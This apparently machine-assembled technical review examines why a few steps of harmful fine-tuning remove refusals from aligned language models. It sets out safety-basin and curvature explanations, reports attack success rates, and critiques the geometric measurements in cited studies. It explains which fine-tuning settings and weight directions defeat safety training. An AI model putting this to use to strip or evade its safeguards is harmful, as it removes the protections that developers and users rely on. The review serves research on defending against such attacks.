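# Loss-landscape and gradient-geometry explanations for the fast removal of safety behaviour

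## How quickly refusals are lost, and two geometric explanations

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Their customers use it to adapt the aligned model for their own tasks, but it can also remove the refusals. In harmful fine-tuning, the training examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers. A few training steps on such examples are often enough to remove refusals, even though the alignment stage used thousands or millions of examples. Two families of geometric explanation treat the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, as a point in a space. Both explain the speed of the removal by how far and in which direction that point must move before refusals fail.

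### What the fine-tuning experiments found

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for five passes (epochs) through the examples. GPT-4 then graded each model's replies to 330 other harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example Llama run processed all the examples in one batch, so five epochs updated the weights only five times.

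Most later work reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends a good deal on how a study recognises a refusal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten of these harmful examples for five epochs, but they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and they got 85.2% on 520 prompts from the AdvBench collection. The looser scoring surely explains part of the gap between 50% and 85%, since a reply can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful, but the test prompts also differ from those of Qi and colleagues and may explain some of it.

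Both of these models are old, but the finding has held up. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five harmful examples for three epochs in batches of four, or about six updates in total. Its refusal rate fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.00–0.05. A hundred examples removed nearly all refusals in six models from four families, but the smallest sufficient number varied. Tulu-3-8B-DPO comes from the same pretrained lineage as the Llama model, yet after ten examples its refusal rate was still above 0.20, the limit for counting the attack as successful, and the attack succeeded only at 25. A geometric explanation therefore has to allow for large differences between models of the same size and lineage.

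Lee and colleagues also scored replies with both a list of refusal phrases and Llama-Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies. In 92% of those cases, the reply contained none of the listed phrases but Llama-Guard rated it safe, so a fall in recognisable refusals somewhat overstates the rise in usable harmful answers.

Larger models do not seem to be more resistant. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for the most damaging training settings and scored the result with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. In their main test, on 21 smaller models, at least one attack per model pushed the score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on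 a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. This small drop matters for the geometry because it shows that the weights had moved to a point where refusals were gone and most of the tested ability remained.

### Weight space and training steps

A model's weights define a point in weight space, which has one axis per weight. Fine-tuning moves this point, and the vector from the old position to the new one is called the update. The update has a direction and a length, which is the square root of the summed squared weight changes. Small changes to many weights add up, so if each of 7 billion weights changes by 0.0001, the update has a length of about 8.4.

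The loss is the number that training tries to make small. In fine-tuning it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, summed over the training examples:

L(θ) = Σᵢ −log p(answerᵢ | promptᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together. An answer with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. An aligned model gives compliant answers to harmful requests a low probability, so harmful fine-tuning starts from a high loss.

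The gradient g lists the slope of the loss along every axis, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights the opposite way,

θ_new = θ − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, sets how far. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight goes down by 0.2. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for Llama with AdamW, a common refinement of this rule that rescales the slopes, so that early steps change most weights by roughly the learning rate itself. Five such steps, all in the same direction, would shift a weight by about 0.00025.

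Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes along a direction. Near a minimum, moving a distance x along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λx². Moving 0.1 along a flat direction with λ = 1 raises the loss by 0.005, while the same move along a sharp direction with λ = 100 raises it by 0.5.

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and a change to a matrix has structure that is hard to see in a list of its entries. Any matrix is a sum of pieces at right angles to one another. Each piece is one column multiplied by one row, and has a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero. For example, if a change has two pieces with singular values 3 and 1, its rank is 2, and the first piece accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of its squared length.

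Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses this structure to fine-tune with fewer resources. It freezes the original matrix and trains only a low-rank change, written as the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example with a matrix 4,096 wide and a rank of 8. If the matrix is square, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one in 256. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than ordinary fine-tuning for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Lee and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 in their runs, which shows that a change confined to a few directions per matrix is enough to remove refusals, though not that refusals themselves occupy only a few directions.

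### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Much of the argument depends on whether two directions in weight space are related. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A measured cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect by chance.

Take two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions and turn the axes until the second vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is now just the first coordinate of the first vector. Its n squared coordinates sum to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n and the typical cosine is about 1/√n. For large n the coordinate follows a bell curve with that spread, and the average absolute value of a bell curve is √(2/π) times its spread. Hence

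expected |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πn)).

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives the formula for the expected absolute value of the cosine. The absolute value is needed because positive and negative cosines cancel on average. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full limiting distributions of such angles, including those of the most extreme angles in a large collection.

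For 7 billion weights, the formula gives a chance-level cosine of about 0.00001, which is less than a thousandth of a degree from a right angle. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it gives about 0.0002. A cosine of 0.01 between two gradients of a 7-billion-weight model is therefore about a thousand times the chance level. That is still only weak evidence of a connection to safety, because two gradients of the same network pass through the same layers and may share a component unrelated to safety.

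The same reasoning applies to small groups of directions. If d of n perpendicular directions matter for some behaviour, a random update puts on average d/n of its squared length into them, which is about one part in 7 million for a thousand directions among 7 billion. Training paths are far from random in this respect. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* found that a random direction captures orders of magnitude less of a path's movement than the direction along the path does. Random noise is therefore a fair way to test what most directions do, but it reveals little about the direction that training takes.

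### Two explanations

According to the first explanation, the aligned weights lie inside a safety basin, a region in which refusal rates stay almost constant and outside which they collapse. Peng and colleagues introduced the term after adding random noise to the weights of four open models. Their landscape plots the attack success rate, whereas a training step follows the slope of the loss on the harmful examples. On this view, fine-tuning removes refusals by moving the weights out of the basin, and it does so quickly when the edge is close. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add that the distance to the edge depends heavily on the direction. The edge is far away along random directions, which they call the "most-case" landscape, and very close along the worst-case direction, which an optimiser has to search for. They argue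 that harmful fine-tuning moves along nearly worst-case directions.

The second explanation puts the weakness in a small set of directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe it with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. Its entry for two weights is the average product of the two slopes of the log-probability, taken over the model's own outputs. If the aligned model is already optimal on the safety data, a small update Δθ costs it about

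½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

in log-probability on those data. Springer and colleagues hold that a few directions of F have high curvature and the rest almost none. Movement along those few would be expensive for safety and movement elsewhere nearly free.

They focus mainly on harmless training data, where they expect the first steps to miss the sensitive directions and later steps to bend towards them. The explanation can be simpler for harmful data, because the examples train the model to give answers it would otherwise refuse, so the gradient may well point into the sensitive directions from the first step. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a related idea as the dominant explanation for harmless data too, namely that a few training samples have gradients that conflict with safety-relevant directions, and learning from them overwrites the safety training. According to the paper, such conflict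 is sufficient to cause the collapse but not necessary.

The two explanations are compatible, and in the simplest case they describe the same shape. Suppose refusals fail once the safety loss has risen by 0.5. Along a direction with curvature λ, this happens at a distance of √(1/λ), which is 0.1 for a sharp direction with λ = 100 and 10 for a flat one with λ = 0.01. A basin with a few sharp directions is narrow along those and wide along the others. The second explanation adds that the narrow directions are few and that one can find and block them. A basin could also have a nearby edge in a great many directions, each rare enough for random noise to miss, and blocking a handful of them would then achieve very little.

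### Four predictions

1. Random noise up to some size leaves refusals intact. Both explanations imply this, the first because the point is still inside the basin and the second because noise puts so little of its length into the sensitive directions. A refusal rate that fell steadily from the smallest noise upwards would count against both.

2. A harmful direction breaks refusals at a much smaller size than random noise does. The test needs updates of equal length, or at least a common scale for them. Chen and colleagues, for instance, stretch or shrink the fine-tuning update to the length of their random vectors before comparing the two.

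3. A few directions account for most of the loss of safety, so removing them from an update should protect refusals. Only the second explanation requires this. Removing any part of an update also makes it shorter, and a shorter update does less damage whatever its direction. A convincing test therefore compares the removal with an equally large reduction that ignores the supposed safety directions.

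4. The number of steps is roughly the distance to the edge divided by the distance covered per step. An edge at distance 1 and steps of 0.2 give five steps, and a basin twice as wide gives ten. In the quadratic picture above, cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles the width, so a flatter region should also take more steps to leave. The estimate assumes that the steps point the same way, since a winding path takes longer. It also assumes a fixed step length, and whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses the learning rate: doubling it would cancel the benefit of a basin twice as wide.

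## Landscape plots: how far weights can move before refusals fail

A landscape plot directly measures how far an aligned model's weights can move before refusals fail. Researchers choose a direction in weight space, add increasing amounts of it to the weights, and score the model's answers at each point. The evidence for the safety basin comes from these plots. They are hard to interpret because the scale of the horizontal axis differs between studies, and the basin's shape depends partly on how each study scores the answers.

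### How researchers make the plots

The starting point is an aligned model with weights θ and a direction d̂ in weight space. For each of a series of numbers α, the researcher builds a model with weights θ + αd̂, gives it a fixed list of harmful prompts and computes a score S from its answers:

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂).

No training takes place. S is usually the attack success rate, so lower values are safer. The original model is at α = 0, and the curve of f against α is the landscape along that direction. Two directions give a surface, f(α, β) = S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂).

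The direction can be random, with one Gaussian number for every weight, or it can be the difference between two models' weights. If θ′ is the second model's weights and d̂ = θ′ − θ, then α = 1 gives the second model and α = 0.5 gives the average of the two.

What α means depends on the length of d̂, which studies choose differently. Peng and colleagues scale their noise separately for each layer i,

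d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the raw noise for that layer and ‖ ‖ stands for length. At α = 0.1, the change to a layer is a tenth as long as the layer's own weights, so a layer of length 50 gets a change of length 5. The reason for this scaling is that two networks can compute the same outputs with weights of very different sizes, and noise of a fixed size would disturb the network with the smaller weights more. Other studies do add noise of the same size to every weight, and their α is then the typical change in a single weight. An α of 0.1 on the first scale and an α of 0.003 on the second cannot be compared directly.

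### A flat floor and a steep edge

Peng and colleagues plotted four aligned models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. At each point, the model answered the first 80 AdvBench prompts with random sampling turned off. They again scored the replies by checking for refusal phrases. With 80 prompts, a change in one reply's score moves the curve by 1.25 percentage points.

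In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original value for some distance around the aligned weights and then rose almost like a step. This flat-bottomed basin also appeared on surfaces plotted along two random directions. It kept its shape when Llama Guard 2 replaced refusal phrases as the way to judge attack success, and when the test used a second set of prompts covering 11 prohibited uses. The basin's width and depth varied between models, and Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

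Peng and colleagues first saw evidence that the aligned weights are not a sharp point surrounded by unsafe models on the straight line from the Llama-2 base model to its chat version, where the attack success rate was flat near the chat model. The result might have been different, since a few training steps can remove refusals. Keyword scoring also produced errors on this line. With the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes just repeated its instructions, and the scorer counted these replies as refusals because the instructions contained refusal phrases.

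To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. It is the average safety margin over randomly perturbed models,

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α, β, …)], with S < S_max,

where E means the average, α and β are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and S_max is the worst possible score, which is 100 for an attack success rate in per cent. They stop at 0.5 because the models are completely broken beyond it. In practice they average over three single random directions, since the average over eight was hardly different.

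Read literally, the condition S < S_max can make VISAGE insensitive to the width of a basin. Take a basin with an attack success rate of 0 for α between −0.2 and 0.2 and of 100 everywhere else. Averaging S_max − S over all perturbations gives 40, because the safe part covers 40% of the range. If the condition excludes the points with a rate of 100, the average is 100, and it would still be 100 for a basin half as wide. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. In the basin explanation, the speed of harmful fine-tuning depends on the distance to the edge, and therefore on width, which VISAGE measures indirectly at best.

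VISAGE scores separate models that look alike before any noise is added. On all 520 AdvBench prompts, the four unperturbed models had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%. Their VISAGE scores were 90.40 for Llama-3 (with Llama-2's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation), 85.32 for Llama-2, 82.04 for Mistral and 77.37 for Vicuna. But the paper gives two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 77.37 in its table of system prompts and 73.26 in the table accompanying its fine-tuning results. Different random directions might explain the difference. At 4.11 points, it is larger than the 3.28-point gap between Llama-2 and Mistral, so ranking models with similar scores means little. Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict the risk of fine-tuning, but their fine-tuning comparison covers only Llama-2 and Vicuna, and two models are too few to establish that it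 can.

System prompts also change the score a great deal. Removing Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's default system prompt lowered its score from 74.11 to 20.78, while replacing that prompt with Llama-2's longer and more explicit safety instructions raised it to 85.66. Llama-2 lost less than five points without a system prompt. A basin therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so comparisons between models need to hold the prompt fixed or at least report it.

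Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of harmful fine-tuning. They saved Llama-2 after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and placed these checkpoints on a surface. One axis ran from the aligned model to the harmfully fine-tuned model, and the other used a second run on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples. The harmful run left the low region, while the mixed run stayed inside it. They chose these axes because a surface made from random directions would have shown almost no movement.

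The plot is the basis for the claim that harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of its basin, but it doesn't fully support it. The surface passes through a model that had already lost its refusals, so the path had to end at a high point. The plot's axes are also in units of the fine-tuning updates, whereas the random-noise plots use units of layer length, so comparing them doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the weights as far as random noise has to move them before refusals fail.

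### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

That comparison needs a common unit of length, and *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides one. This paper is an early version of the study of most-case and worst-case landscapes from the previous section. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the 2026 version as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The early version tests the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on refusals (AdvBench), general knowledge (the multiple-choice test MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

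Chen and colleagues add noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. This moves a model with d weights a distance of about σ√d, or about 251 for 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003.

All four abilities had basins along random directions. Qwen2.5-7B refused every test prompt up to a noise size of 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores were constant up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell more gradually, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006. The refusal basin was as wide as the general knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral.

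A few curves could miss dangerous random directions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. A direction forms a strict basin if noise along it leaves the benchmark score exactly at its best value. They drew 100,000 samples and used the Clopper–Pearson method, which converts a count of successes into a confidence interval for the true share. At 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions form a strict basin at noise size 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. With that many samples, the lower limit is only about a quarter of a percentage point below the observed share, so sampling error has little effect on these results.

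The inconsistent noise sizes are a bigger problem. The test result is reported for 0.01, but the raw programming scores are zero from 0.006 onwards, and the description of the strict test gives a range of only 0 to 0.003. For a related result on refusals, the main text gives a noise size of 0.003 and the appendix gives 0.03. The test is still good evidence that most random directions behave alike, as both geometric explanations predict, but it is poor evidence for where the edge lies because the scale could be off by a factor of three or even ten.

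In the worst-case direction, the edge is close. Chen and colleagues searched for this direction with an optimiser that increased the loss step by step, and they reset the direction to a fixed length after each step. For the plot, they gave it the same length as the random noise. In all three models, every ability was at its worst by the first plotted point, so the curves overlap and the plot gives only an upper limit on the width. If the points were spaced 0.0005 apart, as in the table of raw scores, the first is about 42 from the original weights, and the edge could be anywhere below that. The optimiser may also have missed the worst direction, in which case the true edge is even closer.

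Moving the weights in this direction damages general knowledge, mathematics and programming as well as refusals. Harmful fine-tuning usually does little damage to general ability, as Hossain and colleagues' attacks showed. The worst-case direction therefore proves that very short moves can cause damage, but a different direction may be responsible when a model loses only its refusals.

For their third type of plot, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and extended the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights, again stretched to the length of the random noise. They compared three kinds of data:

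- For data similar to the original training data they used Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version that the model's developer had trained further. The landscape looked like the random one.
- One epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower and sharper basin.
- Ten steps on harmful AdvBench data gave a direction along which all abilities collapsed quickly. The model answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is" and no content.

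The order fits the idea that harmful data push the weights in a more dangerous direction than harmless data do. But the stretching hides the actual distances, which Chen and colleagues list separately:

| Change from the aligned Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
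| To the Qwen2.5-7B base model | 25.98 |
| To Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 |
| Random noise of size 0.003 (basin radius) | 250.99 |
| To Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

The harmful run moved the weights only about 1/3,500 of the radius of the random basin. If the model had stopped refusing by then, it did so far inside the edge measured with random noise, but the table of distances gives no attack success rate for this run to confirm that. The plot for harmful data therefore also stretches a ten-step update to hundreds of times its real length. This stretching may have caused the general collapse in that plot, and the model at the true end of the run could be in much better condition.

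The base model leads to the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. It has not had the training that teaches refusals, yet its distance from the aligned model is only 26, about a tenth of the basin radius of 251. The radius describes what happens along typical directions and does not guarantee that refusals survive a move in a chosen direction. Chen and colleagues accept this for harmful data. They expect abilities to survive inside the radius only when the fine-tuning is benign, and their theorem for arbitrary directions covers a length of 0.01.

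Training can also move a model's weights further than the radius without ruining the model. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is at a distance of 359 from the original, whose basin Chen and colleagues assume to be the same size. They nevertheless describe all fine-tuning configurations in the table as lying within the basin.

In the random landscape, larger Qwen2.5 models have wider basins. Chen and colleagues found no real basin at 0.5 billion weights, and the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. Measured as a distance, the radius also scales with √d, so it is about four times as long for the 32-billion model as for the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models should resist fine-tuning better. However, Hossain and colleagues successfully attacked models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which suggests that the extra width does not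 help much against harmful data.

### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, put the dependence on direction into the definition of the basin. They use two directions. One is the alignment update, d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned. The other is the harmful direction, d_harm = θ_harm − θ_aligned, where θ_harm is the aligned model after harmful fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they computed the harmful direction from 10 to 500 examples out of four collections of harmful data. The narrow safety basin is the set of points

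θ + α d̂_aligned + β d̂_harm, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂,

at which the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold, and ε₁ is much larger than ε₂. On a surface plot it looks like a long, thin valley.

Yang and colleagues measured the largest change that each model tolerates along the two directions. The units are relative, so only the ratio within a model is informative:

| Model | Along the alignment update | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
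|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

These ratios agree with the prediction that a much smaller weight change breaks refusals along a harmful direction than along other directions. They don't establish that the alignment direction is special, because the table has no random direction for comparison, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins along random directions too. Nearly every direction may well tolerate a large change, with the harmful one as the exception.

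The defence that Yang and colleagues build on the result penalises movement perpendicular to the alignment update during training, treating all such movement as a stand-in for the harmful direction. But a random direction in billions of dimensions is almost perfectly perpendicular to the alignment update, and random directions are mostly harmless, so being perpendicular cannot be what makes a direction dangerous. The alignment direction isn't safe at every distance either, since moving backwards along its full length leads to the base model.

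Yang and colleagues use cosines to try to connect the harmful direction with the alignment direction. The harmful direction's cosine with the alignment update averaged 0.00063, and the averages for the four data collections ranged from 0.00011 to 0.00085. The figure for random directions was 0.0085. They give the two values as orders of magnitude, 0.0001 and 0.001, and argue that the difference proves the alignment direction carries real safety structure.

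This is hard to accept given the chance level, √(2/(πn)). A random direction should by definition sit at chance, but the reported value for random directions is about 850 times the 0.00001 expected for a whole 7-billion-weight model and more than 40 times the 0.0002 expected for a single matrix. The reported value would match chance for vectors of about 8,800 dimensions. One possible explanation is that the calculation compared much shorter vectors, such as single columns of the weight matrices, and then averaged the results.

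How to interpret the harmful cosine of 0.00063 depends on which baseline is right. It is about 65 times the whole-model chance level, which would mean a faint positive relation to the alignment update. But it is 13 times smaller than the paper's own random baseline, which would make the harmful direction closer to perpendicular than chance predicts. That could be an artefact of positive and negative values cancelling in an average. Either way, the angle is within a twentieth of a degree of a right angle, and the angle for the paper's random directions is within half a degree. Such a small difference can hardly explain why the tolerated lengths differ by a factor of 13 to 67, so the cosines add almost nothing to the tolerance measurements.

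### How scoring produces a flat floor

Chen and colleagues also plotted a likelihood landscape for Qwen2.5-7B, where the score is the probability the model assigns to a text. This landscape is smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge. The floor appears when they instead mark the model's generated answers as right or wrong.

A smooth change in refusal probability can look like a basin when plotted as attack success rate. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful prompt only with a refusal or with compliance, and it always chooses the more probable one. At the aligned weights, the log-odds of refusal are 4, a probability of 0.98. Noise lowers the log-odds by 1 for every 0.05 of α. The refusal probability falls to 0.88 at α = 0.1 and 0.73 at α = 0.15, while the loss on the refusal rises from 0.02 to 0.13 and then to 0.31. The model still refuses every time, so the attack success rate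 stays at 0. Just past α = 0.2, the log-odds become negative and the rate jumps to 100%. If 80 prompts have roughly similar log-odds, their combined curve will have a flat floor and a steep edge, even though the underlying probabilities change gradually.

So a flat attack success rate does not imply that the safety loss is flat. It is even weaker evidence about the harmful fine-tuning loss, which can be steep where no answer has changed yet. The flat floor in attack success rate still matters to users, because they see the model's answers and not its probabilities.

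Peng and colleagues' results with other prompts fit this account. They tested six jailbreak prompts tailored to get past Llama-2's refusals. Four worked on the original model, but slightly perturbed versions often refused them. Small amounts of noise also made a Vicuna model without a system prompt refuse ordinary harmful requests more often. If a jailbreak only barely gets the model to comply, a little noise can restore the refusal. The wide, flat floor appears for blunt requests that the model refuses by a large margin. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found wider basins for easier tasks such as MMLU than for the harder GPQA. They suggest that training reaches flat regions more easily on simple tasks, though larger margins on easy questions would produce the same pattern.

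Chen and colleagues also argue that the basin preserves the meaning of an answer and not only its exact words, which they call semantic stability. With noise of size 0.01 and no randomness in word choice, nine perturbed versions of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a request for help with hacking a government database, but they phrased the refusal differently. The argument is reasonable, but the example is weaker than it looks because every perturbed reply they print begins with "I'm sorry, but", exactly like the original. Those first words may determine whether the model refuses or complies, regardless of how the later wording varies. Comparing the probability of these opening words across noise sizes would help to test this.

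Scoring may also explain a disagreement about whether only safety has a basin. Peng and colleagues say the shape is unique to safety. When they moved Llama-2's weights along the same random direction, its scores on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) changed gradually. They describe performance as highest at the original weights, but their curves for algebra and foreign policy peak at α = 0.2 and 0.15. Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, programming and general knowledge as well. They attribute the disagreement to Peng and colleagues using likelihoods instead of generated answers.

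That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also report a basin on MMLU, a multiple-choice test usually scored by the share of correct answers. The two studies also differ in the models, the scaling of the noise and the number of subjects. A model that barely beats guessing in a subject has no plateau to fall from, which may be why noise could seem to improve Llama-2's algebra. The claim that only safety has a basin rests on one model, one random direction and three subjects. Chen and colleagues have wider evidence, which later included three models that process images as well as text, so their view that many abilities have basins seems more likely to be right.

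### Lost refusals or a broken model

If many abilities have a basin, the edge of the safety basin could be the point at which the model stops working. Keyword scoring can't distinguish a broken model from a working one that no longer refuses, because the output contains no refusal phrase in either case.

Peng and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by an amount α along one random direction and measured perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and is low for fluent writing. It was low between α = −0.4 and 0.4 and higher outside that range. They also printed sample replies to a harmful request and an arithmetic problem. At −0.25, the model solved the problem and began to comply with the harmful request. At 0.25, it refused the request but failed at the arithmetic, claiming that the question lacked necessary information. At −0.5 and 0.5, it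 produced only fragments.

This model seems to have a range in which it writes well but no longer refuses. The sample at −0.25 is consistent with a specific loss of safety, but it is only one reply to one harmful prompt, and the sample at 0.25 suggests that fluent text is weak evidence of ability. Beyond 0.4, a high attack success rate mostly reflects broken text. Llama Guard 2 gives a similar curve, which makes it less likely that broken text explains the whole edge, because a classifier of unsafe content is unlikely to flag such text.

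Chen and colleagues, by contrast, say that models outside the basin lose all their abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, refusals and general knowledge fail at about the same noise size, so a general breakdown is the simplest explanation of the basin's edge in these two models. Mistral-8B loses its refusals well before its general knowledge, and Peng and colleagues' fluent but compliant Llama-2 fits the same pattern. Random noise therefore appears to remove refusals specifically in some models but not in others.

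Directions computed from training data separate the loss of refusals from the loss of general knowledge better than random directions do. Chen and colleagues computed gradients for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of programming answers, one with hidden security flaws and one with sound code. Other researchers had earlier found that training on the flawed code made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The MMLU basin was similarly wide along both directions, but the refusal basin was much narrower along the direction from the flawed code. Along that direction, the model leaves the refusal basin while its general knowledge is still intact, as happens in harmful fine-tuning. Random noise produced this pattern in only some models.

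## What high-dimensional geometry implies about perturbation size

Adding random noise with a length of about 251 to Qwen2.5-7B's weights left most of its refusals intact, whereas Chen and colleagues' training run on harmful data moved the weights by only 0.071. These lengths are compatible because a basin in billions of dimensions can be much narrower in some directions than in others. Simple geometry predicts that the two lengths would differ by a factor of several thousand.

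### Why noise must be longer than an attack

Suppose that refusals depend on only d of n perpendicular directions. Random noise with standard deviation σ has a total length of σ√n, but the part along those d directions is only σ√d long. With d = 100 and n = 7 billion, that part is about 1/8,400 of the total. Noise therefore has to be √(n/d) ≈ 8,400 times as long as a change directed entirely along the sensitive directions to have the same effect. If a directed change of length 0.03 were enough to remove refusals, random noise would need a length of about 251.

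Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for directions with unequal curvature. A random update of length r raises the safety loss on average by about

r² Tr(F) / 2n,

where Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher matrix, is the sum of the curvatures along all n directions. Random noise therefore meets the average curvature, while an attacker can look for the largest. The share that falls into the sensitive directions also varies little, by about 14% from draw to draw for d = 100. This is why a few random plots describe nearly all random directions, and why drawing many more would hardly ever turn up a dangerous one.

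The sum also shows that noise and attacks may break a model for different reasons. If 100 directions have a curvature of 100 and the other 7 billion have a curvature of only 0.0000014, each group adds about 10,000 to the sum, so half of the damage from noise comes from directions too flat to be useful to an attacker. The edge of the random basin could be the point where billions of tiny losses add up. That would fit the general breakdown at the edge in Llama and Qwen, and it would make the width of the basin a poor guide to how far an attack has to move the weights.

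The measured lengths put a rough upper limit on d, the number of sensitive directions. At σ = 0.003, the part of the noise in those directions has a length of 0.003√d. If refusals survive this noise but not a directed change of 0.071, then 0.003√d is below 0.071 and d is at most about 560. This limit assumes that the harmful run did remove refusals and that the d directions are equally sensitive. If their sensitivity varies, an attack follows the most sensitive ones, and the number of moderately sensitive directions could be much larger.

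A large gap between the random noise a model tolerates and the smallest attack that breaks it is no evidence that safety occupies a special subspace, because even a linear classifier has such a gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through an example in which two classes meet at a flat boundary. Only the direction perpendicular to the boundary matters, so d = 1. The shortest change that flips the label has length 0.1 regardless of the number of dimensions, while the tolerance for random noise grows with that number. At 2,500 dimensions, the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the shortest change that flips the label. The simple argument gives a ratio of √2,500 = 50 for typical noise, and about 21 if no more than 1% of noise draws may flip the label, so the figures agree well enough. Any behaviour that fails at a roughly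 flat boundary will look much more robust to random noise than to a chosen change.

Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between, where an attacker can choose the best change but only within a random subspace. If the subspace has m dimensions, it contains on average m/n of the squared length of the ideal direction, so the attacker needs a change √(n/m) times as long. This suggests that LoRA's restriction offers little protection. In the earlier example, LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the matrix. A random subspace with that share of the dimensions would make the required change only 16 times as long, and an attacker using LoRA can do better than that because training adjusts both of its thin matrices.

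Actual fine-tuning is not random either. Springer and colleagues use their theorem as a null model and collect findings that contradict it. In one, harmless instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps, which would be extraordinarily unlikely for random updates. They also cite sudden failures as evidence against the null model, since random overlap should cause gradual damage. That evidence is weaker because the scoring alone can make gradual damage look sudden.

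### A guarantee from averaging over noise

The d/n argument depends on how many directions are sensitive. Chen and colleagues also use a theorem that requires no such assumption, only the model's average score under noise. It comes from image recognition, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted a classifier that no small change to an image could fool. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Chen and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead. For a score S between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

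S̄(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

which is the average score of a cloud of models around θ.

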